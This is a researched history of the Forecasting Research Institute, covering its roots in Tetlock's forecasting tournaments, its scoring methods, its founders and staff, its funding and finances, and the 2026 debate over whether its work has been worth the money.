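# The Forecasting Research Institute: its founding, its founders and its history

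## How did the Forecasting Research Institute come about?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a US nonprofit that studies how to make accurate forecasts on high-stakes questions and make them useful to decision-makers. According to FRI's *About FRI*, it assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about AI progress, biological weapons and nuclear risk, develops methods for outcomes that are hard to forecast, and compares policies by their likely effects. FRI grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) who is now its chief scientist, and launched publicly in December 2022.

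### Forecasting tournaments and the Good Judgment Project

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and researchers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues call these "level-playing-field competitions", in which a famous professor and an unknown amateur are scored the same way.

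Tetlock ran small tournaments of this kind from 1984 to 2003, in which 284 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The experts often did only slightly better than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extend a trend. Those with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues. This summary comes from *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*, a grant write-up by Open Philanthropy, which later became FRI's main known funder and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

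Forecasting accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that a president will leave office by the end of the year scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the president leaves and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if the president stays. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

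Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Some researchers also add the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles the scores for a yes-or-no question, so scores from two studies are directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

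According to Open Philanthropy, Tetlock's findings about experts alarmed people in the US intelligence community, and the community's research agency, IARPA, set up a far bigger contest. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest as four tournaments held between 2011 and 2015, with five university teams competing. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers belonged to one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions and won by a wide margin every year.

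It also ran randomised experiments inside the contest. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report on the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to take or skip a training module of about 45 minutes, which taught them, among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened before. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of performers, the 60 "superforecasters", into five elite teams of twelve.

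The superforecasters pulled further ahead in the second year, when they should have slipped back towards the average if their first-year results had been luck. In the first week a question was open, they averaged 0.25 on the doubled Brier scale, where lower scores are better, while untrained people working alone averaged 0.46. By the last week, the averages were 0.07 and 0.26. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as the untrained people were in the last, when weeks more news was available.

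The superforecasters had better teammates as well as better records, so their second-year lead reflects both individual skill and the help of their teammates. The popular claim that they did 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information is based on a news article, as Open Philanthropy noted. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. The project showed that some people can forecast geopolitical events months ahead, but it did not test whether anyone can forecast a catastrophe decades ahead or tell a government what to do about it.

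### From the Penn grants to a research agenda

The Good Judgment Project ended in 2015. That December, Tetlock suggested on Twitter an "Alpha Pundit Challenge", which would turn prominent commentators' vague predictions into numbers. Open Philanthropy contacted him, and in March 2016 it recommended $500,000 to Penn for Tetlock to use at his discretion on his forecasting work. The other project under discussion was a set of tournaments based on adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design or carry out a study together to find the source of their disagreement. Experts on both sides of a polarised issue would write forecasting questions about it and then answer them. Open Philanthropy called the grant speculative and worried that Tetlock would have little time for the projects.

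That month, Tetlock was already discussing some of what FRI later did. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he suggested clusters of near-term indicators that would show whether AI was advancing fast enough to disrupt labour markets. He also recommended that each side in the dispute over when "strong AI" would arrive propose questions it expected to predict better than its opponents, and that the more accurate side win.

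A larger grant followed in the summer of 2017, for a project called "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster". Tetlock, Mellers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were to build and test a system that rewards people for good reasoning in a shared debate, and to look for "super analysts" who can tell strong arguments from weak ones. The original award was $1.3 million. The usual figure of $1.55 million includes $250,000 added in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock’s “Making Conversations Smarter, Faster” Forecasting Project* (2017).

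In October 2021, Open Philanthropy made a smaller grant that was more directly relevant to FRI. *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning* describes $275,000 for a team under Tetlock to plan "a possible large-scale forecasting tournament" about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events, which the Good Judgment Project had not covered.

Besides Open Philanthropy, the backers included Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It had assessed Tetlock's plans in November 2020. *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* explains that Founders Pledge thought the possible benefit was enormous but saw a high chance of getting no usable tools. Its members paid for the research agenda that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They first posted it on 6 January 2022, eleven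 months before FRI's launch, and it is the nearest thing FRI has to a founding document. In the acknowledgements, they thank Josh Rosenberg, now FRI's chief executive. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, became FRI's research director.

The agenda starts from a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can score a question about next year rigorously, but it may have little to do with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A question about 2070 can address that risk directly, but nobody can score it in time. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a "second generation" of forecasting tournaments to address ten such challenges, from writing good questions to keeping dangerous information out of them.

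They also address the objection that forecasting existential risk is pointless if accuracy falls to chance within a few years. They reply that forecasters can be useful without seeing far ahead, because people who revise their short-range forecasts quickly and well could still guide small policy adjustments in time. That is plausible, but it assumes that somebody can identify the short-range events that matter, and the agenda acknowledges that no one yet knows how fast the link between early indicators and distant outcomes weakens.

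One design in the agenda was a hybrid tournament, in which teams try to write explanations that move other teams' forecasts in the right direction. In spring 2022 Tetlock's group advertised for participants in a tournament of this kind. The call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, includes a remark by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy that his organisation had not funded the tournament. So the 2021 planning grant may have been for something else, perhaps a later and larger contest. The 2022 event became the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Tetlock's group had just completed when FRI introduced itself.

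### The announcement of December 2022

Tegan McCaslin (2022) posted *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* on 13 December 2022 on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The post explains why forecasting had not caught on as a tool for decisions. Earlier researchers had chosen the conditions that gave the cleanest evidence about accuracy, and had produced "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap". An accurate forecast is of little help if no decision depends on the question it answers.

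FRI proposed two kinds of research. Its foundational research would address gaps in the science of forecasting: how to forecast very unlikely events, outcomes that are far off or impossible to observe, and subjects too complicated for a single forecast. Its translational research would adapt forecasting to practical use by finding questions that bear on decisions, mapping important disagreements and learning where forecasts help most. The post listed four projects for the next two years.

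The Good Judgment Project needed a year of real questions to find its superforecasters. FRI wanted a forecasting proficiency test that would identify accurate people quickly and cheaply.

A conditional tree for AI risk links events that will be settled within a few years to an outcome decades away. Each forecast in the tree gives the probability of one event if another happens, and the aim is to find early events that ought to change people's minds. In the agenda's invented example, the first branch is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; if it does not, the chance is 10%. Across the tree's four endpoints, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. For comparison, another tree starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series,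 and the result does not change any of the later probabilities.

Karger and colleagues turn this contrast into a measure, the evidence ratio. For an early event A and a later outcome X it is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not-A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two branches),

where ε is a small constant. A good question drives the two averages apart and brings forecasters closer together within each branch. In the example, the programming question opens a gap of 35 percentage points in the growth forecasts and the baseball question a gap of zero. What the ratio measures, though, is how much an event would move forecasters, who may be wrong about what matters. FRI's own study of AI risk along these lines appeared in August 2024, when McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues published *Conditional Trees*.

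Some forecasting questions can never be resolved, such as how many lives a mask mandate would have saved, because nobody can observe the same epidemic both with and without the mandate. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting proven forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. Forecasters are asked to suppose that the policy starts at once with all else equal. Without that assumption, a forecaster who thinks masks work may still expect more deaths where there is a mandate, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad.

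The paper uses a game to explain why forecasters would seek the truth under such a rule. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching alone. The first two stop being equilibria if Bob and Charlie know that at least one player always does the serious work, and if everyone expects that work to lead to the same number. This is why the method requires forecasters with strong records.

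In a randomised experiment with checkable questions, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that had no reason to feel accountable for accuracy. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. The experiment is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it works for questions about the distant future, where two diligent teams can share the same mistake, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in the agenda.

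FRI's **epistemic audits** would help organisations reduce their uncertainty, find the disagreements that affect what they should do, and guide their decisions. McCaslin's post gives no further detail, and this is the vaguest of the four plans.

### The founding date

Accounts of when FRI began range from 2021 to 2023. The 2021 date probably comes from the planning grant, but that money went to Penn. In spring 2022, the call for tournament participants still described the organisers as Tetlock's research team and did not mention an institute. FRI later wrote in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that it ran the XPT in 2022. That is a fair description of the people involved, but the forecasting closed on 31 October, six weeks before FRI existed publicly.

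The legal evidence suggests that FRI was formed in 2022. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, gives 2022 as the year of formation and lists a first tax return for the year ending December 2022. Another directory entry, *Forecasting Research Institute FRI*, has "Established in February 2023", which is the date of the ruling on tax-exempt status. The same entry shows revenue of $5,352,800 for the period to December 2022, so FRI must have existed by then. Its assets were only $320 less than its revenue, which suggests that FRI had hardly begun to spend and that others paid for the XPT. Open Philanthropy also dates its earlier support for FRI to December 2022.

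In spring 2026, Rosenberg wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that FRI had been operating for "a little over 3 years", which also puts its start in the winter of 2022–23. FRI most likely became a legal entity in 2022, on a date the directories don't give, and launched publicly on 13 December. The early January issue of the Forecasting Newsletter (2023) likewise says that FRI "launches publicly".

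## Who founded it and who has run it?

At least three people have been described as founders of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI): Philip Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger. In its launch post, FRI introduced a "core team" of six (Tetlock, Michael Page, Rosenberg, Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs) without calling any of them a founder. Rosenberg has since said that he co-founded FRI with Tetlock "and others", and Karger describes himself on his CV as "Cofounder and Research Director" from 2022.

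The evidence that Tetlock co-founded the institute comes from other people's writing. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) lists only university posts under "Experience", but Rosenberg names him as a co-founder. The blog Astral Codex Ten also did so when it reported the launch, according to *Forecasting Research Institute*, an index of its posts.

"Founder" has no legal meaning for a US nonprofit, so Rosenberg's "and others" could also include Page, McCaslin or Jacobs. The core team did not include Barbara Mellers or Pavel Atanasov, who had done much of the earlier work with Tetlock. Atanasov continued to publish with Tetlock and Karger, most recently on a faster way to find skilled forecasters.

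Karger was involved before 2022 as a co-principal investigator on three grants. Two were for the XPT and dated 2020: $1.5 million from the Musk Foundation and $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The third was Open Philanthropy's 2021 planning grant.

### Tetlock, Karger and Rosenberg

**Philip Tetlock** earned his doctorate at Yale in 1979 and spent most of the next three decades at the University of California, Berkeley, with five years at Ohio State University in between. He moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2011, the year the IARPA tournaments began, and holds a chair there in psychology, political science and the Wharton business school. His best-known books are *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), on the accuracy of political experts, and *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. The first won the American Political Science Association's prize for the best book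 on government, politics or international affairs.

Two of Tetlock's other interests shaped FRI's programme. One is "what if" questions about history, on which he co-edited *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) and *Unmaking the West* (2006). Such questions, like FRI's questions about the effects of policies, have no observable answer. The other is adversarial collaboration, which he and the psychologist Cory Clark have promoted since 2022 as a reform for the behavioural sciences. He has joined adversarial collaborations on racial attitudes and on whether conservatives think more rigidly than other people. FRI later used the method on disagreements about AI risk.

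By 2026, Tetlock was FRI's president as well as its chief scientist. He has kept his chair at Penn, and many of his papers since 2022 have little to do with FRI. They cover censorship in science, taboos among psychology professors and how well historians judge the past.

**Ezra Karger** was a forecaster before he did research on forecasting. The Good Judgment Project named him a superforecaster in 2015, while he was a graduate student in economics at the University of Chicago. He was the most accurate forecaster in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2018, and in 2019 he was on the most accurate team in FOCUS, an IARPA programme on counterfactual questions. In 2024 he won a forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, after placing seventh in an earlier one.

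He joined the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago as a resident scholar in 2019 and has been an economist there since finishing his doctorate in 2021. In much of his economic research, he uses historical or administrative data to estimate the effects of policies. For example, he has studied school closures in the 1918 flu pandemic and whether stay-at-home orders kept people at home in 2020. He also helped build a weekly index of US retail sales, and developed reciprocal scoring with Tetlock, Mellers and Joshua Monrad.

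As research director, Karger has led several of FRI's main studies, and he was a co-principal investigator on Open Philanthropy's first large grant for the institute's work (2022–2025). He has also advised Open Philanthropy, FRI's main known funder, since 2023, though his CV does not specify what he advises on. FRI has never been his only employer, and EconPapers' *Details about Ezra Karger*, updated in June 2026, still lists the Chicago Fed as his workplace.

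**Josh Rosenberg**, the chief executive, came to FRI from GiveWell, where he managed research. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He has said he moved into forecasting largely because "many people are making very intense claims" about what AI will soon do to the world, and he wanted to examine those claims rigorously. He also speaks for FRI when outsiders question the value of its work, and he has described partnerships with government agencies and AI companies, though FRI keeps the details confidential.

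The order of names on FRI's papers is some evidence of how the three divide the work. In psychology, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who oversaw it. Economists often list names alphabetically, but none of the papers below does so. The first three orders come from Tetlock's CV, and the fourth from *Todd Jones*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago page about one of the co-authors.

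| Paper | Karger | Rosenberg | Jacobs | Tetlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT results, journal version (2025) | 1st of 5 | 2nd | 3rd | last |
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk, journal version (2025) | 2nd of 8 | 1st | 3rd | last |
| ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting (2025) | 1st of 7 | not listed | 4th | last |
| Chicago Fed working paper (2026) | 1st of 15 | 14th | not listed | last |

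Karger is first author on three of the four papers, which fits his title of research director, and Tetlock is always last, in the senior author's position. Rosenberg led the study of why people disagree about AI risk, so he has done research as well as management. By 2026 he was listed next to Tetlock at the end, where supervisors usually appear. That may reflect a change in his work, but one paper is weak evidence for it, and author order doesn't show who hires people or decides what FRI studies.

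### The first chief executive

Rosenberg was probably not FRI's first chief executive. The Org, an online staff directory, lists Page Hedley as FRI's "Chief Executive Officer and Senior Advisor" from December 2022 to July 2023. The launch post mentions a Michael Page but no Hedley, and they are almost certainly the same person.

The evidence is that Michael Page's career matches Hedley's. *Michael Page*, a staff page from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a research fellow with a law degree from Cornell who had been policy and ethics advisor at OpenAI. CSET also names Page as project lead of Foretell, a platform where a crowd of volunteers forecast the answers to questions about technology and security. The Org lists the same fellowship, law school and OpenAI title for Hedley, and credits Hedley with founding and managing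 Foretell. An Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast also calls Hedley a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

Neither biography mentions the other name, so it remains an inference that both names belong to the same person. The inference is strong, because otherwise two people would have had to hold the same unusual job at OpenAI and then run the same small forecasting project. It also explains why a member of the core team seems to drop out of FRI's history and a chief executive appears with no earlier mention.

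Page began as a lawyer, clerking for a federal appeals judge and then litigating at Williams & Connolly and the Public Citizen Litigation Group. Foretell was close to what FRI called translational research, because it chose questions for their relevance to policy. In January 2022 it became part of INFER, a larger programme that the University of Maryland and the company Cultivate Labs ran to support US government decisions. After Page left CSET, Open Philanthropy recommended a $52,500 grant to support short projects while Page considered what to do next, citing Page's expertise in forecasting and AI policy. Open Philanthropy, FRI's main funder, therefore already knew and had supported its chief executive when FRI began.

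Rosenberg most likely took over in July 2023, but The Org gives a single period for Hedley's two titles, so Hedley may have stopped being chief executive earlier. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) introduced Hedley as a senior advisor at FRI in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a podcast of 22 May 2025, so Hedley seems to have stayed on, or later returned, as an advisor. The Org gives no reason for the change. It also lists Hedley as AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, from April 2024 to April 2025.

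Hedley became better known for campaigning against a plan to end the OpenAI nonprofit's control of its for-profit business. Not for Private Gain, an open letter of April 2025 that Hedley co-wrote and signed first, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. The letter argued that the nonprofit had a legal duty to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and that no sale price could make up for losing control of the company building it. The other signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates.

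Hedley signed as a former OpenAI employee ("OpenAI 2017-2018"), and FRI did not sign. The campaign got part of what it wanted. According to Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2026), the attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. One requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. The group still called the outcome "a major loss for the public".

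### The staff

When it launched, FRI was looking for research analysts, data analysts, content editors and research assistants to work remotely. The author lists of its early reports show who did the research, but they do not separate FRI's employees from its contractors and outside collaborators.

The XPT report of August 2023 had ten authors. Five came from the core team: Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, McCaslin and Tetlock. The others were Molly Hickman, Rose Hadshar, Kayla Gamin, Taylor Smith and Bridget Williams. Page, the first chief executive, was the only core team member not listed, which suggests that Page managed the institute and left the research to others.

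McCaslin later led the 2024 study of conditional trees. Jacobs worked on nearly everything, including the XPT, both early studies of AI risk and ForecastBench. Hickman worked on the XPT and both AI-risk studies. Hadshar contributed to the XPT report and to the first report on why people disagree about AI risk, published in January 2024. Avital Morris, who also worked on both AI-risk studies, is one of the few whose job title is on record. *Meet the team*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes Morris as a former FRI research analyst who now writes for the nonprofit. Otto Kuusela and Sam Glover first appeared as authors on the conditional trees study.

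Kuusela, listed second after Karger, is the only one of these early analysts named on the 2026 working paper. The others may still have been at FRI, which runs several projects at once. Most of the names on the paper are new to FRI's publications, partly because Karger and Kuusela wrote it with academic economists such as Kevin Bryan and Basil Halperin. Connacher Murphy, Dan Mayland, Ria Viswanathan and Rebecca Ceppas de Castro also co-wrote it.

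FRI has also added people whose main work is not running studies. Simas Kucinskas joined in research management and Matt Reynolds in communications, though Reynolds is also an author of the 2026 paper. Luca Righetti, a senior advisor, has published his own estimates of how much AI raises the risk of biological attacks and co-wrote FRI's study of expert forecasts on that question. Rosenberg has said that forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research of this kind, because decision-makers can't see from a probability alone which arguments lie behind it.

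Rosenberg was still chief executive in spring 2026. FRI's team page listed Karger as director of research that March, according to Longterm Wiki.

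## Who pays for it, how large has it grown, and has the money been well spent?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended nearly all of FRI's known funding. Much of the money came from Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting, over three years |
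| March 2023 | $150,000 | Debate between forecasters who disagree about AI risk |
| 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the XPT report |
| November 2023 | $60,000 | Analysis of past forecasts |
| April 2024 | $125,000 | Red-line evaluations of AI |
| April 2024 | $100,000 | Benchmark of AI forecasting |
| October 2024 | $358,850 | Tripwire evaluations of AI |
| October 2024 | $1,071,000 | Panel of AI experts, over two years |
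| February 2025 | $10,080,000 | General support, over three years |
| **Total** | **$18,325,525** | |

The awards of December 2022 and February 2025 make up 89% of the total, and neither was specifically for AI. Open Philanthropy described the first as support for a new forecasting platform and tests of different forecasting techniques. The second was for research on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and early warning signals, according to the grant write-up *Forecasting Research Institute*.

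The five awards for AI projects total $1,804,850, a tenth of all the funding. Yet Rosenberg has said that most of FRI's funding has gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting research. If so, FRI must have funded most of its AI work from the two general awards.

The funder made all five AI awards under its AI risk programme, not its forecasting programme. Open Philanthropy paid for three months of work on red-line evaluations, which test for capabilities that would make an AI system unacceptably dangerous. It later supported work on tripwire evaluations, whose results are meant to trigger a response. It funded the benchmark, a joint project with the lab of Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, through its call for tests of AI agents on important real-world tasks.

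The $75,000 prize was for work FRI had already published. Coefficient Giving says in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it wanted to encourage challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants.

FRI is the funder's largest forecasting grantee. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"* lists ten grants from March 2021 to February 2025, worth $28.3 million in total. FRI received $16.4 million of that, about twice as much as the next largest recipient, ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory.

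### Budget and staff

US charities report their finances each year on a tax return called Form 990. Intellispect reproduces figures from FRI's return for 2023. Siviq reproduces figures from the return for 2024, along with contributions for the two previous years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $5,352,800 | $225,000 | $3,014,850 |
| Total revenue | $5,352,800 | $235,026 | $3,099,314 |
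| Spending | almost none | $1,435,017 | $2,293,916 |
| Assets at year end | $5,352,480 | $4,207,371 | $5,071,589 |

FRI's revenue was low in 2023 because of how it accounts for grants. It uses the accrual method, under which a charity usually counts a firm promise of a multi-year grant as revenue in the year of the promise. Its 2022 revenue is exactly twice the $2,676,400 that Cause IQ lists as a Good Ventures grant for "Advancing the Science of Forecasting", so FRI probably recorded two equal instalments that year and was still spending the money in 2023. The 2023 contributions exactly match the funding for the AI forecasting project and the XPT prize.

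The December 2022 award was $952,875 larger than the revenue FRI booked that year, and the difference doesn't appear in its 2023 revenue either. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the award in June 2023. Part of the award may also have gone to an institution that worked with FRI, but that is a guess.

The 2024 return also suggests that there was another funder. The four awards of 2024 and the $60,000 that Good Ventures lists for the analysis of past forecasts account for all but $1,300,000 of that year's contributions. Such a round remainder looks like one or more grants from somebody else, but the public version of the return withholds donors' names.

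The return gives the amount by which large private donors exceeded 2% of FRI's total support, a measure of how far a charity relies on a few rich backers. For FRI's first three years, 2% was $173,599 and the excess was $5,948,051. If a single donor accounted for the whole excess, it gave the sum of the two, $6,121,650. That is exactly what FRI booked in 2022 and 2023 plus the awards of $60,000, $125,000 and $358,850, so the donor is almost certainly Good Ventures.

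No other private donor, then, can have given more than $173,599. The 2% limit doesn't apply to charities that have broad public support, such as those that manage donor-advised funds. The unexplained $1.3 million probably came through one of these charities, as the grant for the expert panel must have. If not, it came from at least eight smaller donors. Even if none of the $1.3 million came from Open Philanthropy, the known awards account for 85% of FRI's contributions up to the end of 2024.

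Donors also restricted some of the unexplained money. At the end of 2024, $2.66 million of FRI's $5.03 million in net assets was restricted to particular purposes or periods, up from nothing a year earlier. The known awards that FRI booked in 2024 total only $1.71 million, so at least $0.95 million of the restricted money is unexplained. If that money was for AI, AI's share of FRI's earmarked funding is higher than the list of awards suggests.

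FRI reported no income from services in 2023 or 2024, so any AI companies and government agencies it advised in those years did not pay it fees.

Spending rose by 60% in 2024. FRI spent $886,493 on salaries and benefits, and paid $501,943 to forecasters, $318,546 to consultants and $213,237 to contractors. Its largest contractor, Quorum Research, received $194,844 for a platform for running forecasting studies. Rosenberg earned $164,289 including benefits. Tetlock took no pay, although he is listed on the tax return as working 30 hours a week for FRI. FRI also received donated services worth $511,472. Paying for them would have raised its costs by more than a fifth.

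The number of employees is less clear. The directories list three for 2023, and the 2024 return lists zero because FRI leases its staff from Rippling, which acts as their employer for tax purposes. Both returns also mention eight full-time employees and more than 20 academic, scientific and part-time collaborators. Eight is plausible for 2024, because it implies an average cost of about $111,000 each, but FRI used the same sentence in both years, so it doesn't show how fast the staff grew. Payroll, which rose by 70%, is a better guide. In 2024 FRI also had 22 people working for it outside the United States, 19 of them in Europe.

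The 2023 return also lists Michael Page as chief executive and treasurer until July 2023. The Org lists Page Hedley's term as ending that same month, so the two are almost certainly the same person.

FRI has probably grown a good deal since 2024. The February 2025 award alone is worth $3.36 million a year, nearly one and a half times what FRI spent in 2024. FRI also already had enough reserves to cover two years of spending at the 2024 rate. If it spends the award and its reserves over three years, its budget will average about $5 million a year.

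### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting for years before it created a dedicated programme. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the programme on 19 February 2024. Benjamin Tereick had joined to lead it, and Javier Prieto moved over from the AI governance team, which had handled forecasting grants until then. They wanted forecasts to improve high-stakes decisions, but Tereick wrote that they were still uncertain which kind of project was most promising.

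The announcement drew immediate doubts. According to a note on the forum version, Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), several commenters questioned whether forecasting deserved philanthropic money at all.

The programme lasted about two years. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving was inviting applications for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason, and planned to give away $8–10 million. Applications closed on 6 February. On 25 February it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* saying it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it will still make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

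Neither notice gives a reason, so the closure isn't clear evidence that the funder thought forecasting had failed. The funder may have decided that forecasting was mainly useful for its work on AI and should be part of it. FRI is better placed than most forecasting groups for such a change, since the funder's AI programme had already supported it five times and FRI's general grant runs until about early 2028. After that, FRI may have to compete with other AI projects for most of its budget, and a study of nuclear risk or of forecasting methods in general would be harder to fund.

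### The dispute over value

In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch argued that the effective altruism movement should stop funding forecasting. Abramovitch is a good forecaster. He ranked first on the prediction market Manifold for about a year and made a five-figure sum on Polymarket, where people bet real money.

Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain, saying that supporters of both start with a tool they like and then look for a problem it might solve. Abramovitch estimates that the movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Spending on animal welfare has got hens out of cages, and spending on malaria has saved lives, but Abramovitch sees no comparable result from forecasting. Donors can reasonably fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but then they have to stop funding the ones that fail. Abramovitch suspects that forecasting persists because it is fun and has become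 part of the movement's culture.

According to this account, FRI had received grants in the "10s of millions". The known awards come to $18.3 million, or $19.6 million with the unexplained contributions of 2024, so the figure is somewhat high unless FRI has had later awards that aren't public. It also includes money FRI hadn't yet spent. FRI had spent about $3.7 million by the end of 2024, and more than half of the $18.3 million arrived only in February 2025. A fair test of FRI's results should use the $3.7 million, plus whatever it has spent since.

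Another of Abramovitch's arguments doesn't apply well to FRI. Abramovitch says that if forecasts were valuable, donors would pay forecasters to answer important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools instead. This is a reasonable complaint about the field, but FRI spent more than a fifth of its 2024 budget on paying forecasters and chooses its questions for their importance.

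In his reply, *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Rosenberg concedes that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream I've long had for it", and that he is uncertain whether it will do enough good in future. But he argues that FRI fills gaps that prediction markets leave. A decision-maker may want to know how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and markets are poorly suited to questions about cause and effect. They also offer little reward for forecasting unlikely or distant events, and they give traders a reason to keep good arguments private.

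Rosenberg makes three kinds of claim about FRI's results, the most important of which concerns its confidential advice. He says FRI has informed AI companies' decisions on their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company must have in place as its models become more capable. He also says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at government agencies in the US and UK.

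Rosenberg also points to public use of FRI's research. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index and reports by the think tank RAND cite it, as do newspapers and magazines. In its call for AI forecasting tools, Coefficient Giving treated ForecastBench as an existing standard and asked anyone proposing a new test of accuracy to show that it would be better. This is good evidence that people find the research useful, but citations don't show that the research changed anyone's decisions.

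Rosenberg's best public example of FRI's work changing a decision is a request for proposals from Coefficient Giving for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in the XPT expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also suggested that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle the disagreements about AI's impact. Both findings were reasons to pay for new, harder tests. Rosenberg says the funder told FRI that the XPT had played a part in the request, and the public write-up cites the tournament.

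This is a real but modest example of FRI's influence. Coefficient Giving is FRI's main funder, and it might have asked for better benchmarks anyway. The example is also not much of a return on the $18.3 million, because the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund funded the XPT before FRI existed. FRI's grants paid at most for analysing and publishing the results.

Rosenberg thinks FRI should be compared with policy think tanks or with groups that publish measurements for anyone to use, such as Our World in Data and the AI research group Epoch, because their benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. Since governments and donors are spending billions on AI policy, he thinks it makes sense to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. The comparison is fair, but it does little to show that FRI's money has been well spent. Rosenberg himself has been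 disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of such groups, so they don't provide a standard for judging FRI.

Two commenters questioned whether FRI's influence on AI companies' scaling policies has been good. One replied that the policies are poor or ignored, so FRI should not be proud of helping to shape them. The other feared that FRI had made them worse, because superforecasters in the XPT thought human extinction from AI very unlikely, a view the commenter found absurd. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work for such decisions has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. That weakens the second objection, though both groups could still be wrong about those risks.

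The harder problem is that outsiders can't check the confidential cases. A critic raised this with Rosenberg, who agreed that saying forecasts informed a policy isn't enough. FRI has mostly shared the details with its funders and asked them to judge. Open Philanthropy's decision to give FRI $10 million in 2025, after two years of watching its work, is therefore some evidence that the work is useful. But a funder isn't a neutral judge of a project it has already backed, and Karger has advised Open Philanthropy since 2023.

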